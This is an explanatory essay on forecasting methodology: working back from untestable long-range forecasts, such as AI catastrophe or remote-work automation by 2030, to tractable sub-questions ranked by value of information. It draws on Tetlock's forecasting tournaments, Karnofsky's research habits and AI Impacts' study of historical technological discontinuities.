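# Working back from a forecast that cannot be tested to the questions that can

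## What the method is and when a forecast needs it

Working back from a forecast is a research method for questions about the future that nobody can check in time to use the answer. A researcher starts with one of these questions, called the *ultimate question*, for example whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. She writes down what she currently believes about it and why. Her reasons depend on narrower questions, called *sub-questions*, some of which she could investigate this month. Of those, she investigates the ones whose answers would do most to settle the ultimate question, then revises her forecast.

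Forecasting research developed around questions that are easier to test. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which volunteers put probabilities on precisely worded events, such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year or whether the president of Tunisia would flee into exile within six months. Such questions resolve quickly, so a forecaster soon gets a score and can learn from it. The political scientist Philip Tetlock led the winning team. Scoblic and Tetlock report in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) that by the end of the tournament, his top performers scored 30 percent better than career CIA analysts with access to classified information. These top performers became known as *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions.

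### What makes a forecast intractable

A question is *tractable* if someone can answer it with the time, data and money available. A forecast is *intractable* if nobody can work out a dependable probability for the event, or find out soon enough whether the probability was any good. A forecast tends to be intractable when its date is distant, the event has no precedent, its terms are vague, or feedback is lacking.

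Forecasts become much less reliable the further ahead they look. Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters become harder and harder to tell from random guessers at three to five years out. In his *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock said that superforecasters could assign probabilities 400 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could at 80 days, but even that fivefold gain falls far short of the year 2100. A distant date doesn't rule out a good forecast by itself. Astronomers can say where the planets will be decades from now because they can calculate with laws of motion, but international politics has no agreed laws of that kind, and thousands of its variables interact.

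Without laws to predict from, forecasters usually count how often similar things have happened before. A one-off event gives them little to count. *Limits of Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, says intelligence analysts do quite well when they extrapolate from the present, but little better than random guessing when they forecast a break from the norm or a wholly new development. A forecast about a one-off event can still be tested, though. Analysts had no table of past cases to tell them whether Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Abbottabad in May 2011, yet they gave odds on it, and the raid settled the question.

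Vague terms also make a forecast hard to test, and waiting longer doesn't help. Forecasters check for them with the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not. The questions people most want answered tend to fail. Warren Hatch, chief executive of the forecasting company Good Judgment, compared two business questions in *Luckbox* magazine. What market conditions would look like after the pandemic matters to every firm but has no definite answer. The average US tariff rate on Chinese imports on 31 January 2022 has a definite answer, but few firms could plan around it. Forecasters call this the trade-off between rigor and relevance. To *operationalise* a question is to word it precisely enough that people can later agree on the answer, and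 doing so nearly always loses some of what made the question interesting.

Feedback lets forecasters improve and helps everyone else decide whom to believe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, single out slow feedback and the lack of good proxies as the special difficulties of forecasting human extinction. If one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5 percent and another puts it at 50 percent, neither will get a score for decades, or ever if humanity goes extinct.

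A forecasting tournament held in 2022 asked both short-range questions, which could soon be tested, and long-range ones, which could not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent to the scores that language models went on to reach on three benchmarks, while domain experts had given 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. These results showed both groups that they had underestimated AI progress, and by how much. On the long-range questions, they had only argument to go on. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. The track record does not settle whom to trust either, because the two groups performed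 about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, as the institute found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Another way to get feedback on a far-off question is *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock favour. Two teams of proven forecasters each try to predict the other team's median forecast, and they learn within days how well they anticipated each other. But the three researchers concede that two teams can converge on a shared misconception. Working back to sub-questions tests forecasts against actual events, though only forecasts on the sub-questions, not on the ultimate question.

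### Probability as a degree of belief

A probability here is a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone is given what she knows. Scoblic and Tetlock wrote in 2020 that good forecasters put 68 percent on a COVID-19 vaccine being widely available by the end of March 2021. That figure expressed the forecasters' confidence, not how often vaccines arrive over a long run of pandemics. Such probabilities can still be checked against outcomes, because over many forecasts, the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 70 percent should happen about 70 percent of the time.

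A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event on the supposition that another has or has not happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock offer an illustration with made-up figures. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI scores above 70 percent on a certain programming test by 2030. If it does, the chance that the world economy is growing by more than 15 percent a year by 2045 is 45 percent. If it does not, the chance is 10 percent. Someone who holds these beliefs must, before knowing the test result, put the chance of such growth at the average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is:

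0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 10% = 27.5%

That 27.5 percent is the *prior*, the probability held before learning an answer. The *posterior* is the probability held afterwards, here either 45 or 10 percent. Because the answer would move the forecast so far, the programming test is a *crux* for the question about growth. The authors' deliberately silly alternative is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. That question is precise and will resolve on schedule, but its answer is useless to anyone interested in economic growth, because the chance of explosive growth is 15 percent whether the team wins or loses.

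### The loop in five steps

One ultimate question from outside AI, taken from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), is whether climate change will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100. The steps below follow an imaginary researcher as she works on this question, using invented numbers.

1. **State the belief.** She writes down a probability, say 10 percent. A rough number is enough, but it has to be a number, or she will not be able to tell later whether anything has changed it.
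2. **Trace its grounds.** Why 10 percent, and not 1 or 40? She finds that she is assuming substantial warming, that people leave places which become too hot or dry to farm, and that governments will do little to help them stay.
3. **Split the grounds into checkable questions.** McCaslin and colleagues suggest the average global temperature in 2040 as a nearer question that would shed some light on the far one. It is nearer, but she would still have to wait for it. Her assumption about migration has a part she can check now: of the farming districts with the worst droughts since 2000, did most lose more than a tenth of their people to migration? Census offices may already hold the answer.
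4. **Rank the questions by how much uncertainty each should remove.** She thinks a yes is 40 percent likely and would raise her forecast to 16 percent, while a no would lower it to 6 percent. (The weighted average is 10 percent, as it has to be if her beliefs are consistent.) She does the same for her other candidates and compares them. The expected reduction in uncertainty is the *value of information*, or VOI.
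5. **Investigate and revise.** She gets the census data. If the answer is yes she moves to about 16 percent, looks again at what the new figure rests on, and goes round once more.

The ranking has to account for both how far an answer would move the forecast and how likely that answer is. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock compare two events that bear on nuclear extinction. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would raise the risk dramatically, but they put its probability at less than one in 100,000, so a forecaster who watches for it will almost certainly learn next to nothing. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea that kills a few people is far more likely, between 1 and 10 percent, but would barely change the long-run risk. Useful questions ask about events that are more likely than the attack and would move the forecast more than the skirmish.

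A researcher using this method may find that no answer she could get this year would shift her forecast, because everything it rests on is as untestable for now as the ultimate question. She then understands her belief better but knows no more about the future. A question that will resolve in three months seldom needs the method, since she can make a forecast and wait for the result.

### Splitting to compute and splitting to investigate

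Breaking up a hard question is old advice, but people usually give it to improve an estimate, which is not the purpose here. Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* recommends splitting the big question, estimating each part independently, and combining the estimates into an overall forecast. This is called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who enjoyed working out rough answers to seemingly unanswerable questions.

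Tetlock and Gardner, in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (2015), the appendix to their book *Superforecasting*, retell the case of Peter Backus, a single man in London who estimated how many potential partners the city held. He began with about six million people and multiplied by the share who were women (50 percent), single (50), the right age (20), university graduates (26), attractive to him (5), likely to find him attractive (5) and likely to be compatible with him (10). His answer was about 26 women. (The rounded factors in the retelling actually multiply to just under 20, which is close enough for this kind of work.)

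Halving any factor in the multiplication halves the answer, but some factors are more worth investigating than others. The share of Londoners who are women is a matter of public record, so more time spent on it would be wasted. The 10 percent for compatibility is a guess that could be off by a factor of five in either direction, and a few dates would be informative. A researcher who splits a question in order to investigate it therefore works on the compatibility guess and leaves the rest alone. She doesn't need a complete set of factors either. The drought question above is useful because it provides evidence about one of the assumptions, even though it isn't a factor in any calculation of the number of people displaced by 2100.

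### Where the method comes from

Tetlock and Gardner advised forecasters to separate a problem into its "knowable and unknowable parts" and make their ignorance explicit. In the same appendix, they tell forecasters to leave some questions alone, such as who will win a presidential election twelve years away. They point out that nobody in 1940 could have named Dwight Eisenhower, then an obscure army officer, as the winner in 1952. Leaving such questions alone is sound advice for a forecaster who wants a good score, but it is less help to a government, or to anyone else who has to act on some view of the distant future whether or not the question is fair.

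Tetlock was already working on that problem in 2015. He told the *Edge* class that critics could compare forecasting tournaments to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp-post because the light is better there. His remedy was the *question cluster*, a set of small, resolvable questions that each provide a little evidence about a large one. To judge whether China was becoming more aggressive, one might ask about clashes around contested islands, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that such events might each have a local cause and not add up to aggression. Tetlock agreed that they need not, and said that a cluster can shift a debate towards one side without proving anything. He suggested measuring the shift by estimating how likely each event would be under each of two rival views and taking the ratio. An event that is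 equally likely under both views favours neither, however dramatic it looks.

In 2020 Scoblic and Tetlock combined the idea with scenario planning, which means imagining several different futures in detail without assigning them probabilities. They used four scenarios for China in 2050 (triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding) from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. For the triumphant scenario they proposed signposts such as whether China would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than ten percent in 2023. They argued that a good cluster of questions is varied, so that no single fluke dominates, and includes some that could count against the favoured scenario. The argument is reasonable, but their article reports no test of it. In 2022 Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledged that they had no objective way to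 ensure that people choose such indicators well.

Foretell, a forecasting site run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tried a simplified version of the method. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick 2020) broke three scenarios for 2025 into predictors, such as rising tension between the United States and China, and then broke those into things that can be counted. About 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students, supplied the predictions. The team then measured how far each prediction departed from the historical trend, scaled by how much the series normally varies. For US-China tension, the four departures were 0.9 for falling trade, 1.1 for fewer visas of one type, 0.5 for worsening public opinion and zero for Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace, which average to about 0.6. Giving trade more weight and airspace less raises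 the figure to 0.8, and the data can't show which weights are right. The team chose not to compute a score for whole scenarios because it thought this would magnify the errors without adding insight.

Foretell became part of a larger programme called INFER in 2022, and later the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The procedure there is called *issue decomposition*. Cultivate Labs, the company behind the forecasting platform, developed it from techniques that US intelligence analysts use. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022), analysts start with a strategic issue and identify its drivers, the factors that directly influence where it is heading. They divide the drivers into sub-drivers if necessary, then give each one signals, which are specific events or metrics that people can forecast. After the forecasts are made, the analysts recombine the pieces into a dashboard,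 a summary report or an index.

Clusters and decompositions both cover future events. The five-step loop also includes questions about the past and present, like the one about drought, whose answers may already exist and only need to be found. The person who draws the diagram also has to do more. An arrow from a signal to a driver shows that the two are connected, but to rank the questions, someone has to state how far each possible answer would move the forecast. McCaslin and colleagues asked experts on AI risk to do this, using diagrams they call conditional trees.

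## Stating the current belief and tracing what it rests on

A forecaster can't tell how far an answer would move her forecast until she has a forecast and some idea why she holds it. In *Learning By Writing* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes reversing the usual order of reading widely and then forming a view. He writes down a conclusion when he has barely started reading, then looks for its weak points to decide what to read next.

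### Writing the answer before doing the research

Karnofsky starts from a claim that would be important if true and might be true. He reads the one to three most prominent pieces on each side and talks to a few people who know more than he does. Then, long before he is qualified to have an opinion, he writes one down and defends it as boldly as he can. He lists the weaknesses in his case, picks a sub-question, and reads about that. As soon as his view changes, he rewrites the claim, sometimes switching sides, and repeats the process. When he can no longer easily find weaknesses in his own argument, he shows a draft to other people so they can look for them.

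His example is the claim that human life has gotten gradually and consistently better throughout history. He read the relevant parts of two books that defend it, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, and looked for critics. The critics he found wrote mostly about how peaceful hunter-gatherers were. In his first draft, he argued roughly that life has improved throughout history, and that the best data come from the last few hundred years because people kept few records before that. He noted that some people claim the earliest times were better, but argued that hunter-gatherers were very violent, so those times probably fit the same trend.

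He then argued against his own view. All his charts came from books that might be biased, so he ought to look for charts that supported the opposite view. He had only skimmed the critics on violence. And even if hunter-gatherers were violent, the rest of their lives might have been good.

Karnofsky had already written that a huge number of charts show improvement over the last few centuries. If he had studied one of them closely and found it wrong, he would still have had all the others. Checking them one at a time could have gone on indefinitely, because "has life got better?" breaks up into a separate question for every measure of the quality of life and every period. For the whole of the time before farming, he had only a quick skim and an assumption that the same trend extended back that far. Because he had stated his claim about all of history, he noticed that evidence about hunter-gatherers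 could overturn it and another modern chart could not.

He then tried the opposite position, that hunter-gatherers had got some important things right, such as gender relations and mental health, and that agriculture had made life worse in ways humanity is still recovering from. He now thinks both positions are wrong. After several more revisions, he concluded that gender relations before agriculture seem to have been bad, and that violence was high among hunter-gatherers but probably rose further after farming began, before falling at some unknown point. He returned to the original question only after reaching these conclusions.

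This is one man's account of his own habits, and he doesn't know what he would have learned by reading first. He also says he often realises after a massive investigation that most of it was unnecessary, and that half the time he ends up agreeing with the conventional wisdom. But the point about the charts doesn't depend on his experience, because a researcher who hasn't yet said what she thinks can't tell which facts would count against it.

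Karnofsky states his claims in words, while Luke Muehlhauser, in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022), wants a number as well. For long reports on questions like when transformative AI will arrive or how hard it will be to align, he tells researchers to attack the big question directly and reach a quantitative answer, even though they can't fully justify it and will revise it later. He also tells them to show people scrappy drafts early. He looks for researchers who are willing to skip any "rabbit hole" that is unlikely to change the approximate bottom line, which they can judge only if they already have a bottom line.

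### Keeping a record of grounds

It is often hard to tell from a paragraph of argument how well its author knows each part. Chana Messinger's *Speedrunning Model Building*, an undated write-up of a 30-minute workshop she ran, gives a quick procedure for finding out. Participants pick a claim they believe and write down the chain of reasons they believe it, leaving out reasons that would only persuade someone else. Under each step they write its actual source, such as two hours of research, a person they trust or a headline on Twitter. They circle the steps that matter most to the argument and, for each one, name a different value that would change their mind. Then they decide what to look into.

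One participant said that if the world could expect less than 0.75 degrees of warming in 50 years, climate change would no longer seem the most important thing to work on. Messinger was impressed, but wouldn't hold anyone to a figure they had made up on the spot. Her evidence that the exercise works is informal feedback from participants.

*Giving the "Is That a Lot?" Rationality Workshop* uses the cost of saving a life to show why the value matters. The philosopher Peter Singer long cited figures in the hundreds of dollars when GiveWell's estimates were in the thousands. The paper asks people whether his argument for giving still persuades them at $300, $3,000 and $30,000. Someone who would give the same answer at any price learns that the price isn't one of their reasons.

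Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017) gives a longer list of the sources a reason can have. He distinguishes careful reading from skimming, studies he feels qualified to judge from studies he doesn't, and simple arguments that seem robust from complicated ones that seem questionable. He also says when he has no real source. In a report on insomnia, he guessed what various trials would cost, then told readers that the numbers came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

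In a simple working record, the researcher can note beside each reason for her belief whether it rests on data, an argument, an analogy, a trusted person or a hunch, and what finding would overturn it. These labels help her decide how to check each reason. For data, she should ask whether newer figures exist and whether the figures measure the right thing. An analogy may fail if the two cases differ in a way that matters. If she trusts a person, she should find out what that person is relying on, because it may be the same data she has already counted. A hunch usually needs more thought before she can check it.

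The record also helps with a problem raised in the comments on Muehlhauser's tips. He had written that one-off papers of under 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding. A reader objected that research has always advanced through short pieces that other people criticise and combine. Muehlhauser agreed that this can happen, but said it almost never works when different authors build on each other's minimal papers, because they lack the context and tacit knowledge that a single author or team carries from one paper to the next. Someone who writes down why she asked each sub-question and what she expected to follow from the answer passes on at least some of that context.

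### An example: half of remote work by 2030

Suppose a researcher estimates a 20 percent chance that, by the end of 2030, AI will be doing more than half of the remote work that people now do for pay. The researcher and her estimate are invented, but the studies she draws on are real. We won't know the answer for four years, which is too late for a student choosing a career or a government planning to retrain people.

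Her hasty defence of the 20 percent has three grounds, concerning ability, carry-over to ordinary jobs, and adoption. She thinks AI will probably be able to do most self-contained remote projects by 2030, because its results on them are improving fast. But a lot of remote work isn't self-contained, and she expects AI to be slower at the parts that depend on clients and colleagues. She also thinks employers take years to hand work over, even to tools that can do it.

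**Ability.** She relies on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the written brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority vote whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that pass.

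In October 2025 the best agent had a rate of 2.5 percent. Other agents' failures included corrupted files and an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. By the middle of 2026 the best rate was 16.1 percent, for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's page on the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

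That is a rise from one project in forty to two in five within thirteen months. Several models contributed to the middle of the rise. In its July update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety found that three new models from two companies all beat every model it had evaluated before. The latest jump comes from a single model, and Anthropic lists three other recent models at between 17.9 and 21.3 percent. Our researcher still takes the trend seriously because companies have tended to catch up with each other's models, but that is her argument and not part of the data.

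The index also shows that her question is vague. In October 2025 the best agent completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. That is 1.2 percent of the money, about half the percentage of projects it completed. To make "half of remote work" measurable, she will have to choose between projects, hours and pay.

Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs interaction with a client, such as tutoring, and work that needs a team, such as project management. They kept 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork, and they note that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded work.

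Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own employees' tasks that require gathering context, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models scored 65 percent on average against the standards Epoch applies to people, which doesn't mean that they finished 65 percent of the jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is one small employer with unusual work, but these results are a reason not to read 41.3 percent on the index as 41.3 percent of jobs.

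The researcher can't learn from them how long the gap will last. For that she turns to someone she trusts, Epoch's Anson Ho, who had earlier tried to automate his own job. Hong and colleagues recount that AI failed all of his tasks, but that he forecast this would change by the end of the decade. His view counts against hers. Her only reason for still expecting AI to be slow at dealing with clients is a feeling from her own use of chatbots, which kept losing track of what she had told them, so she writes "hunch" in the record.

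**Adoption.** She expects employers to move slowly because her old firm went on using paper forms for years after it bought software to replace them. This is an analogy from a single case, and better evidence is available. *Work at the Frontier* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients are evidently changing what they hire people to do, but this doesn't show how much of the old work they have stopped buying from people, which is what she needs to know.

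| Ground | What it rests on | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do most self-contained remote projects by 2030 | Data: the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. Argument: other companies will catch up and the rise will continue | The best score is still below 50 percent at the end of 2027 |
| AI will be much slower to learn work that depends on clients and colleagues | Hunch, from using chatbots. Some data from Epoch; Ho's forecast points the other way | A model meets Epoch's employee standard on most of its tasks by the end of 2027 |
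| Employers will take years to hand over work that AI can do | Analogy with one firm's paper forms | Clients have already halved the hours they buy from people for work in which AI matches professionals, such as simple audio editing |

The thresholds are guesses, like the 0.75 degrees in Messinger's workshop, and she can change them only before she looks at the evidence.

Without the record, she would probably have kept reading about the index, since it has the most data and is often in the news. But she already expects AI to do well on self-contained projects. Her forecast is 20 percent rather than 60 because of her beliefs about carry-over and adoption, for which she has only a hunch and an anecdote. Karnofsky was in a similar position with his many modern charts. She will need to do some arithmetic to choose between these two weaker grounds.

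### Whether people know their own reasons

So far the researcher has taken her own word for why she believes what she does. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are often wrong about this. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everybody denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often supply a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, without having observed the actual one.

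Muehlhauser has admitted to the same difficulty. After giving probabilities that various animals are conscious, he wrote that he had "limited introspective access to the reasons why my brain has produced these probabilities". He reproduces the passage in *Reasoning Transparency*.

The researcher may likewise have got her 20 percent from a confident friend at dinner and found the Remote Labor Index afterwards. But the shoppers were in a worse position than she is, because the stockings were identical and gave them no good reason to report. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report their thoughts fairly accurately while thinking them, but are much less reliable when they reconstruct their reasons later. That is a reason to fill in the record while forming the forecast. Even if the record is wrong about where her forecast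 came from, she can still use it, because to choose an investigation she has to know what the forecast ought to depend on now, which may not be what first put it into her head.

She needs to know whether the findings in the last column would change her forecast, and she can try imagining them. If she supposes that the best score on the index is still 41 percent at the end of 2027, and her forecast stays at 20 percent, then ability was not one of her grounds. But she may mispredict her own response, just as language models often fail to predict which answers will change their forecasts. It is safer to write down the change she expects, then compare it with the actual change once the answer comes in.

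People also think they understand how things work better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of them and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. The overconfidence was much stronger for mechanisms than for facts, procedures or stories, so a researcher should be most suspicious when a belief rests on a claim about how something works.

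"Employers will take years" is a ground of that sort. To write out the steps, she has to say who in a firm decides to stop paying a freelance bookkeeper, what that person compares, and what delays the decision. The delay might come from a contract, a worry about liability, or just nobody having got round to it. She will probably find that she doesn't know, and each gap could become a sub-question.

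The researcher can expect to find out what she doesn't know by writing out the steps behind her forecast, but she shouldn't expect the exercise to correct the forecast. She still has to gather evidence. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who tried to explain how a policy such as cap-and-trade would work rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions on it. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications with just over a thousand people in all. Participants again rated their understanding lower, but their positions did not become more moderate.

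### Whether the first answer gets in the way

Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. This is awkward for Karnofsky, who tells researchers to state a premature view boldly and rebut the counterarguments. The number that Muehlhauser wants could also distort a researcher's judgment, through an effect called *anchoring*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. A number the researcher chose and defended herself might well pull her estimates further than a number from a wheel.

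People form views while they read, whether or not they write them down, so reading first doesn't avoid the problem. Karnofsky says he always seems to have a guess, even when he doesn't want one. Muehlhauser already held four assumptions about consciousness when he began his long report on it, and he finished more convinced of them. He told readers this might be because the arguments were good or because he was as prone to confirmation bias as nearly everyone else. Readers could weigh the second possibility only because he had stated his starting assumptions.

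Karnofsky's main protection is to argue the other side, even when he hasn't been persuaded of it. He says he gets further by noticing how he feels about the best case for each side than by trying to be even-handed from the start. *Considering the Opposite* (1984), by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, offers some experimental support. The researchers gave people with firm views on capital punishment a mixed set of studies about whether it deters murder. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to stop them finding the studies on their own side more convincing. The bias shrank when the researchers told them to ask whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite. This suggests that arguing the opposite works better than trying to be fair, though the participants were judging studies in a single session, not revising a forecast over months.

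His second protection is other people. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* (2022), Karnofsky recommends constantly interrupting the work to check in with someone who knows the topic, partly because writers grow attached to the piece they had in mind and a colleague is less attached. This seems especially worthwhile just after the first draft, when changing direction is still easy.

The researcher with the 20 percent forecast can try the reversal in an afternoon by arguing for 70 percent. On ability, she can easily extend the trend, and on carry-over she uses Ho's forecast. Adoption is harder, until she thinks that old employers may not need to hand over anything, because a new firm that uses AI for nearly everything could undercut them and take their clients. Her firm with the paper forms would have been just as slow to change, and would have gone out of business. She still doesn't believe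 70 percent, but her record listed only one way for AI to take over the work. She adds this second way, noting that it rests on an argument and that she doesn't know how many such firms exist.

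## Splitting the question until something can be checked

The remote-work researcher now has a list of grounds, but some of them are still too broad to investigate. She can't find out in a month whether employers in general will take years to hand over work. But she can split that question into narrower ones, and keep splitting them until she reaches one she can answer.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has organised an online library this way. Katja Grace (2022), who has led the group, describes it as a set of trees. Hard questions that matter for decisions are at the root, and the leaves are questions that researchers can answer but that are harder to use on their own.

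### From sudden AI progress to cotton gins

One root question is whether AI will improve in a sudden jump at around human level. Nobody can observe the answer in time to prepare. If the rise to superhuman AI takes decades, Grace expects people to make it safer in the ordinary way, by building systems, watching them and correcting them. If the rise happens before anyone notices, people would need a solution proved in advance.

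AI Impacts therefore asks how often technologies improve in sudden jumps, and whether there is reason to expect AI to be different. The first question can be divided into smaller ones about particular technologies. Did penicillin cause a sudden fall in deaths from syphilis? Were there already good cotton gins, machines that separate cotton fibre from its seeds, just before Eli Whitney built his in 1793? We may be able to answer such questions from old records.

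In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last updated substantially in 2020, AI Impacts defines a *discontinuity* as abrupt progress far above what people would have expected from the earlier trend. It measures the size in years. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years of progress at the old rate, and only five years have passed, so the progress came 95 years early:

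(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95

A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and a jump of at least 100 years counts as large. The researchers called a jump *robust* if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point was well outside any plausible continuation of it.

AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions and measured 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. There were 88 such jumps, 39 of them large, but many came in trends that were noisy or had few data points. Only 14 jumps, produced by ten events across 12 trends, were both large and robust.

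| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
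| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

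Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Some famous inventions are not on her list of large jumps. US deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used, and penicillin seems to have been not much more effective than the previous drug, though far less terrible to take. Whitney's cotton gin was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are too poor for the jump to count as robust.

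The results offer two different starting points for a forecast about AI. Each trend had, on average, one large, robust jump per thousand years, so someone asking whether AI will have one in the next twenty years might start from 2 percent. But these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in the average trend. If human-level ability is a point on some scale of AI performance, the root question is whether AI will pass that point during a jump. For that question, 14 percent is the better starting point. That figure is probably too high, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and it regards its rates as a loose upper bound.

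Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, people who see a jump in AI progress should expect further fast progress.

### What other technologies can show about AI

In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace told Filan that the right evidence depends on the claim. If people expect AI to progress very fast because it already is, they should check how fast it is progressing. If they say AI is likely to see a huge jump, a natural check is whether other things, such as ships and bridges, see huge jumps, since there are many more of them than AI trends.

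Such a check can show how surprising a jump would be if AI were an ordinary technology, but it can't show that AI is one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in 2018, collects arguments that it isn't. One is that AI could help to improve AI, whereas a cotton gin couldn't help design the next one. The group replied that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. More histories of technologies like bridges won't settle that argument, but the group said it would change its mind if models based on measured relationships implied very fast growth.

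The histories can still show how a jump might happen. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they didn't count towards the Atlantic speed record until they could fly the 1,600 miles across. When their range reached that threshold, years of gradual gains in speed showed up in the record all at once. Grace thinks someone watching rockets could have predicted the missile jump of 1957 in the same way. An AI researcher could look for a similar threshold, perhaps a level of reliability below which firms can't use a system unsupervised. AI Impacts doubts that matching humans is a threshold of this kind, since people vary in skill and machines overtake them at different times on different tasks.

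Only two of the 38 trends concern AI: image recognition (data from 2010 to 2012) and chess (1984 to 2018). Neither had a jump of even ten years. This is very little evidence, and none of it covers the language models people now argue about.

The yardstick also measures how far progress departs from its trend, not how fast it is. A field that is improving very quickly can go from mediocre to superhuman in two years without departing from its trend. For people who want to know how much time they would have to react, a better sub-question is how long machines have taken to cross the range of human skill. Grace told Filan that chess programs took about 50 years to get from amateur to superhuman level. In *Promising research projects* (2018), AI Impacts proposed collecting the same figure for other skills.

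### When to stop splitting

A researcher can stop splitting at a question that someone could answer and whose answer would still matter to the ultimate question. Grace uses both conditions. AI Impacts keeps breaking questions down until they are tractable. When Filan asked what made a sub-question important, Grace said it was how much the answer might change the group's considered views on the higher-level questions.

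The two conditions conflict, because questions further down the tree tend to be easier to answer but matter less. If penicillin had caused a large, robust jump in syphilis deaths, 13 of the 38 trends would have had one instead of 12. That would have raised the share from 32 to 34 percent, which is too small a change to affect a forecast about AI. All 38 histories together did change Grace's view. The researcher should therefore ask whether all the answers she is prepared to find would matter when taken together. If she has time for only one history, she should probably pick another question.

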